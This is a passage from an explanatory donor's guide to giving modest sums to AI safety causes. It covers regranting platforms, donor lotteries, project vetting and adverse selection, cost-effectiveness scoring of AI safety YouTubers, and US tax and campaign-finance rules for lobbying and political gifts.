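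Evaluators rank the projects and say how much each should get before the money would be better spent on the next one. Funders can do the same, or rank the evaluators and let them decide. When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.

Suppose one funder is giving away $300,000 and another $100,000. The first wants a project to get up to $100,000, and the second wants it to get $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller one $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the last $50,000 alone. Neither can veto the other's choice, so a project that one funder loves and the other dislikes can still get money.

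The method descends from one that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) used with six evaluators. Each evaluator stated how much good each additional dollar to each applicant would do, and an algorithm allocated money for each of them in turn. This leaves more room for unusual grants than a committee that has to agree, which will tend to favour grants nobody minds. Evaluators also receive 2% of whatever funders direct through them, which is fair pay for hard work but rewards them for appealing to the richest funders.

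The platform charges another 3%. Lightcone waived both fees on the LTFF's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, since Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, was also an LTFF manager. One reader of the closure announcement welcomed this but thought the fees were the smaller problem. The field is so small that many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. Roles also overlap, since Habryka and Parikh were both evaluators in the first round, Parikh runs one of the funds that paid into it, and Lightcone now hosts that fund. The normal fees on $2 million would come to $100,000, so an ARM Fund donor could reasonably ask whether Lightcone waived them on that fund's money too.

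Funders had tentatively pledged about $24 million to the first round. Lightcone aimed to announce the recommendations by 23 October but missed that date. Later in November, Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy* page announced that the grants had been decided and linked to a report on what the round funded. For prospective ARM Fund donors, that report is a better guide to where the money goes now than the fund's website.

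### Donor lotteries

A donor lottery gives a small donor a chance to direct a large donation. Suppose 100 people each put $1,000 into a pool, and a random draw picks one of them to decide where all $100,000 goes. Each has a 1% chance of directing $100,000, so the amount each can expect to direct is still $1,000. The donors don't have to agree on where to give, but the 99 who aren't picked have no say in where their money goes.

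The lottery helps because research costs about the same for a large gift as for a small one. Suppose 50 hours of research, worth $1,500 at the same wage as before, would let a donor find something 30% better than they would otherwise have chosen. For a donor giving $1,000 alone, that improvement is worth $300, less than the research costs. In the lottery only the winner does the research, so each entrant's expected cost is 1% of $1,500, or $15, while the expected gain is 1% of $30,000, which is still $300.

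| Size of pool | Chance of winning with $1,000 | Expected cost of research | Expected gain after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (no lottery) | 100% | $1,500 | −$1,200 |
| $5,000 | 20% | $300 | $0 |
| $10,000 | 10% | $150 | $150 |
| $100,000 | 1% | $15 | $285 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.1% | $1.50 | $298.50 |

The research is worth doing once the pool exceeds $5,000, and a pool of $100,000 is large enough to capture nearly all of the possible gain. The winner of $100,000 would also have options that a $1,000 donor lacks, such as joining a round of Lightcone Commons, which suggests that funders spend about ten hours if they want to choose evaluators and about 50 if they want to choose projects.

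The 30% is a guess, and the whole argument depends on it. A newcomer may not beat a competent fund even after 50 hours of research. The winner can still give the money to that fund, so the gift need not do any worse, but they will have lost the time. Someone who already knows they wouldn't do the research should give to the fund now. The lottery is also a poor choice for people who give partly to learn about the field, because 99 in 100 entrants will lose and have no reason to study it.

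Entrants also need an operator they trust to hold the money, run a fair draw and carry out the winner's wishes. No public lottery seems to be open in December 2026, although the guide still suggests one. Ten friends could run their own with $1,000 each. The expected gain would be $150 per person on the figures above, but they would have to check their local tax and gambling rules.

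## Choosing projects, organisations or political groups yourself

Anyone who wins a donor lottery or decides not to delegate still has to choose a recipient. A donor with $1,000 and a few hours can find a handful of candidates and ask them some plain questions. Donors who skip the questions tend to fund the groups they hear about most, or projects that better-informed funders have already turned down.

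### Finding a project and checking it

The best candidates are often people the donor already knows. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has recommended grants for SFF in three rounds, argued in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that donors should be most eager to fund work that they understand but outsiders find hard to judge.

Donors without such contacts can start from public lists. Mowshowitz's list has a website where readers can sort organisations by mission, funding need and Mowshowitz's confidence in them. A highly rated group may not need money. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, got the top rating in 2025 with a note that it needed no funding for now. The list opens with Mowshowitz's own nonprofit, and Mowshowitz declares a conflict of interest over the top pick, Lightcone Infrastructure. The list is also a year old, so it is more useful for finding organisations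 than for deciding which ones need money.

A donor can then ask each candidate what another $1,000 would pay for. A good answer is something with a price, such as computing time, a flight or two weeks of an assistant's pay. But Mowshowitz warns that if donors give only when something valuable is about to collapse, organisations have a reason to leave their best work unfunded, and the ones that budget carefully lose out. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on AI safety, agrees in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026) that always trying to be the donor of last resort is "generally uncooperative and bad". A reasonable compromise is to avoid groups that clearly have enough money, without demanding proof of desperation from the rest.

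Some organisations say another donor will match the gift. Stein-Perlman thinks matching pledges are usually deceptive, so it is worth asking what the matching donor will do with the money if nobody else gives.

The donor should also ask who else the project has asked for money, who refused, and why, because the answers can affect the decision more than anything in the proposal.

ControlAI, which campaigns for a pause on advanced AI, accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more, according to *Stop donating to AI safety research* (2026). The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, by contrast especially wanted individual donors "at any amount" because they would show that it had broad support, according to a list quoted in *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* (Eevee, 2025). A $50 gift would show that about as well as a $1,000 gift, so a donor who mainly wants to help show broad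 support can give less and spend the rest elsewhere.

Mowshowitz advises donors to match their research to how large the gift is for them, and to do only as much checking on a small gift as is worth their time. For $1,000, a few emails and an evening's reading are probably about right. Someone who would otherwise keep putting off the decision and give nothing should do less.

### Why other funders said no

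Small donors are often the last people a project asks for money. If large funders have already backed the projects they liked, those still looking for money will be worse on average than the full group that first applied, which economists call *adverse selection*.

If 20 out of 100 projects are good, and funders support 15 of the good ones and five of the others, only five of the remaining 80 are good. A donor who picks one of those 80 at random has about a 6% chance of finding a good project, down from 20% at the start. A project that no funder has looked at still has a 20% chance of being good, but on a public website it can look identical to one that funders rejected.

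*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) describes disguised cases, mostly from the LTFF, and reports that other funders or private donors later funded many of them. One academic proposed what looked like a new line of safety research in a field that none of the fund's managers knew. A scientist in a neighbouring field told Linch it was standard work there. Another applicant had produced neither results nor an explanation after an earlier grant. Some applicants raised more serious concerns, such as credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data.

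Several donors told an LTFF manager that they had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would fund them anyway, and donors could provide the money sooner. The LTFF had already rejected some of those projects.

Refusals can also be mistaken. Linch had doubts about one applicant's history, but another funder paid before Linch had finished checking, and as far as Linch could later tell, none of the worries came true. The managers mainly refused applications because they thought the likely results didn't justify the cost, and a donor with different priorities can reasonably disagree.

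Large funders often can't explain a refusal because it rests on private information, and they are unlikely to take a call about a $1,000 donation. The applicant can tell the donor what reasons the funders gave, and a regrantor who works in the same area may know more. The most reassuring reasons are unrelated to quality, such as a missed deadline or a funder's avoidance of political work. If nobody knows why the funders refused, the donor should assume that the odds are closer to 6% than to 20%.

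Austin Chen replied to Linch that funding projects like these resembles investing in very young companies, where one huge success makes up for 99 failures. Jeff Kaufman objected that an investor can lose only the money, while a grant can do harm, for example by paying for outreach by someone combative and unconvincing. Chen answered that if one project in 100 is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest do nothing, funding all 100 has a total value of +600. If instead two are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, the total is −1,000, and careful screening matters a great deal. Chen's intuition was that the first case is closer to the truth, but neither he nor Kaufman had data.

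Small gifts carry less of this risk. In a comment on Nottingham's *Announcing Manival* (2025), Trevor Levin worried most about adverse selection when the gift is large, the organisation has been around for a while, or the project is risky. Levin added that big funders are more likely to have overlooked small projects, though a donor should now ask whether the project has applied to BlueDot.

### Manifund's attempt to score AI safety work

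A good rating agency would save donors much of this trouble. GiveWell does this for global health, and publishes spreadsheets in which readers can change the assumptions. Manifund tried something similar for AI safety in 2025. Its first piece set out some considerations but, as Nottingham acknowledged, included no model of cost-effectiveness.

In June, Nottingham, Chen and a colleague released Manival, which uses language models to score proposals. The user chooses the criteria, such as the team's expertise. One model searches the web, scores the proposal on each criterion and gives reasons for each score. A second combines the results into an overall evaluation. Levin tried it on a familiar applicant and got a surprisingly low score. The tool had taken off points because it found no information about the team's background, although the proposal contained plenty. Nottingham expected Manival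 to be useful mainly for flagging projects that deserve a closer look.

The first cost-effectiveness figures came in September. Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, started with videos because views are public, while the results of lobbying or research are much harder to count. (Austin is Chen.) They measured each channel in quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar:

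views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment ÷ cost

The audience factor is higher for influential viewers. Fidelity covers how important the message is and how well the video conveys it, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the scorer wants viewers to hear. Costs include unpaid work at market rates, minus any advertising income.

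Good channels scored 150 to 300 adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar, while paying YouTube to promote a video buys about eight unadjusted minutes per dollar. At the good channels' rate, $1,000 would buy 2,500 to 5,000 adjusted hours. These figures are averages over past spending, so the next $1,000 may buy more or less.

Michaël Trazzi, whose channel scored 18, objected that the viewing figures for his short videos were wrong by a factor of ten and that his costs were a third of the stated amount. With those corrections, his score was 389. Abramovitch accepted that the data probably had errors but defended the cost figure, because it counted weeks Trazzi had worked without pay.

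Such disputes depend so much on judgement that better data wouldn't settle them. Abramovitch and Austin give normal ranges of 0.1 to 100 for the audience factor and 0.01 to 10 for fidelity, so two people who agreed on view counts and costs could still reach scores that differ by a factor of a million. The exercise can help a donor compare two similar channels, but it can't show whether a video does more good than a research paper or a meeting with a legislator.

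### One donor's choice of policy over research

Michael Dickens had $40,000 to give and explained the full reasoning behind the choice in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), starting with the cause. Dickens thinks that AI whose goals conflict with ours is the greatest threat to human survival, and that policy and advocacy get far less money than technical research. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) gives a further reason, the "disturbingly high probability" that researchers won't know how to make superintelligent AI safe by the time it arrives.

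Dickens therefore wants a global ban on building superintelligence until someone can prove it safe, but doesn't expect to get one. Dickens puts the chance of extinction at around 50% and regards campaigning for a pause as the least bad of several bad plans.

Dickens looked for a grantmaker to defer to but found none trustworthy enough, so did the review personally, while admitting to being unqualified for it. Most of the money was in a donor-advised fund, which can't support political groups, so Dickens removed several candidates from the main list.

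Three of those left stood out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had just published a widely read book on the danger, and Dickens also counted in its favour that it had been an appealing choice for ten years. Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers, did not answer Dickens's emails about its finances, so someone with $1,000 to give may well not get a reply either. The $40,000 went to PauseAI US, which no grantmaker supported. The group organises protests and letter-writing campaigns about specific bills, which Dickens thought almost nobody else was doing.

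Grantmakers would also withhold support if the group were bad. Dickens's explanation, that most big funders dislike this kind of advocacy whoever does it, is plausible, but the evidence that PauseAI US does it well is weaker. Dickens had reviewed research on protests and found it better than expected, but the good studies covered nationwide protests. PauseAI's protests are small and had produced no large visible effect in the previous year. Dickens thinks most of their expected value comes from a small chance that they grow a great deal.

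Dickens also seriously considered funding work to prevent AI from being bad for animals. If there is a 20% chance that AI which serves people well would still be bad for animals, the next dollar might do more good there, because that work gets much less than a fifth of the funding AI safety gets. Dickens decided against it because advocacy for a pause is also badly neglected, and because a pause would give people more time to work on both problems.

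Most of the commenters were friendly. One, who had given almost $30,000 over the year, said Dickens's posts had inspired much of it, according to a copy of the post with its comments. Another generally distrusted the community's opinions on AI, because many members own shares that would fall if governments paused AI. The main objection was that people who expect human-level AI soon have rarely engaged with good counterarguments. If human-level AI were decades away, a ban would be less urgent and research would have more time to succeed. AI's progress since then has weakened that objection.

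### Lobbying groups or research charities

*Stop donating to AI safety research* goes further in arguing for advocacy and advises donors to move money from 501(c)(3) charities to 501(c)(4) groups. According to the essay, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which it describes as the biggest 501(c)(4) AI safety group, spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while the AI industry spent over $100 million.

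The comparison is misleading because the larger figure covers all federal lobbying by big technology companies, including on taxes, competition law and privacy. OpenAI, whose business is AI, reported about $3 million for the year, which is still about ten times the figure for one safety group.

A better argument is that individuals are free to give to 501(c)(4) groups, while most private foundations, donor-advised funds and corporate matching schemes can't or won't give them much. Coefficient can, but the only notable example in the essay is a $3 million grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2024.

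Dickens replied in the essay's comments that the line between research and advocacy matters more than legal form. MIRI, Palisade and PauseAI US are all 501(c)(3) organisations that do advocacy, and Dickens thought all of them except perhaps MIRI were short of money. PauseAI US employs a full-time lobbyist, which tax law allows within limits. A charity that opts into the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) spending test can spend up to 20% of its first $500,000 of annual spending on lobbying, and a smaller share of anything above that.

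Another commenter disputed the essay's count of Coefficient's policy grants. The essay's author had searched the 158 grants listed for 2025 for the word "policy" and found three. The commenter named five more, each worth over $1 million, including grants to GovAI and the Center for a New American Security. The author conceded that the search was crude but believed that all five recipients were 501(c)(3)s, which would mean the omissions did not affect the essay's complaint about lobbying groups.

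On balance, Dickens has the stronger argument. A donor who thinks advocacy is neglected should look for good advocates and treat their legal form mainly as a tax question.

To allow for the deduction that only charitable gifts earn, the essay works out what such a gift really costs the donor and suggests giving that amount to a lobbying group:

equal-cost gift = gift − (gift − 0.5% of income) × tax rate

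The 0.5% is there because, from 2026, people who itemise their deductions can deduct only their yearly giving above that floor. For someone who earns $5 million, gives $1 million and deducts at 35%, the equal-cost gift is $658,750. Small donors save much less. An itemiser who earns $100,000 and pays a 22% tax rate can't deduct the first $500 of a $1,000 gift and saves $110 on the rest, so the gift costs $890.

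The formula is wrong for the roughly nine in ten US taxpayers who don't itemise. Since January 2026, IRS rules have let them deduct up to $1,000 a year in cash gifts to charities, or $2,000 for a married couple filing jointly, with no floor. At the same 22% rate, a $1,000 gift saves $220 in tax and so costs $780. Gifts to donor-advised funds don't qualify.

| US donor at a 22% rate giving $1,000 to a charity | Tax saved | Equal-cost gift to a lobbying group | Good each lobbying dollar must do to match |
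|---|---|---|---|
| Itemises, $100,000 income, no other gifts | $110 | $890 | 1.12 times as much |
| Itemises, $100,000 income, has already given $500 | $220 | $780 | 1.28 times as much |
| Doesn't itemise | $220 | $780 | 1.28 times as much |
| Doesn't itemise, allowance already used | $0 | $1,000 | The same |

The figures leave out state taxes. A donor who believes that advocacy does twice as much good as research can ignore the tax difference, and one who thinks they do about equal good should take the deduction.

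### Candidates and political committees

Political money for AI safety is less scarce than the 2025 lobbying figures suggest. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, October 2026) described safety-aligned political action committees (PACs), which raise money to influence elections, as a major funding force. One of them, Tomorrow Together, had announced $4 million in spending. Public First, which Anthropic backs, had just given another $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener, a congressional candidate who has long worked on AI safety. Leading the Future, a PAC that opposes AI regulation and launched with more than $100 million, reported no new donations in the third quarter.

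Political spending doesn't reliably get donors the policy they want, either. Leading the Future and its affiliates spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law, in a congressional primary. Bores lost, but the winner has since called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Stein-Perlman told Eevee in October 2025 that some gifts to politicians and PACs seemed five times as impactful as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. That difference would easily outweigh any tax deduction, but Stein-Perlman included no calculation in the comment and offered advice only to people giving at least $20,000. Someone with $1,000 would have to trust the figure or find a candidate on their own.

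Only US citizens and permanent residents may give to federal candidates or PACs. The $7,000 limit per candidate is made up of $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election. An individual can give most PACs up to $5,000 a year. "Super PACs" can accept any amount but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Campaigns must publish the name and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200 in an election cycle, which may matter to a donor who hopes to work in government.

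501(c)(4) groups usually don't have to name their donors. Public First Action declined to discuss its funders with Transformer. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that the group lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. Donors who want privacy may like not being named, but they also can't find out who the other donors are.

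The midterms on 3 November 2026 ended most of the opportunities Stein-Perlman had in mind. A gift to a congressional candidate now would mostly pay off old debts or start saving for 2028, and the Federal Election Commission will set new contribution limits early in 2027. Lobbying groups have more immediate work, because every bill that hasn't passed lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January. They will have to find sponsors again and brief the new members. For a political gift this December, an advocacy group that can say what it will do in the new Congress's first months is a better choice than a candidate.
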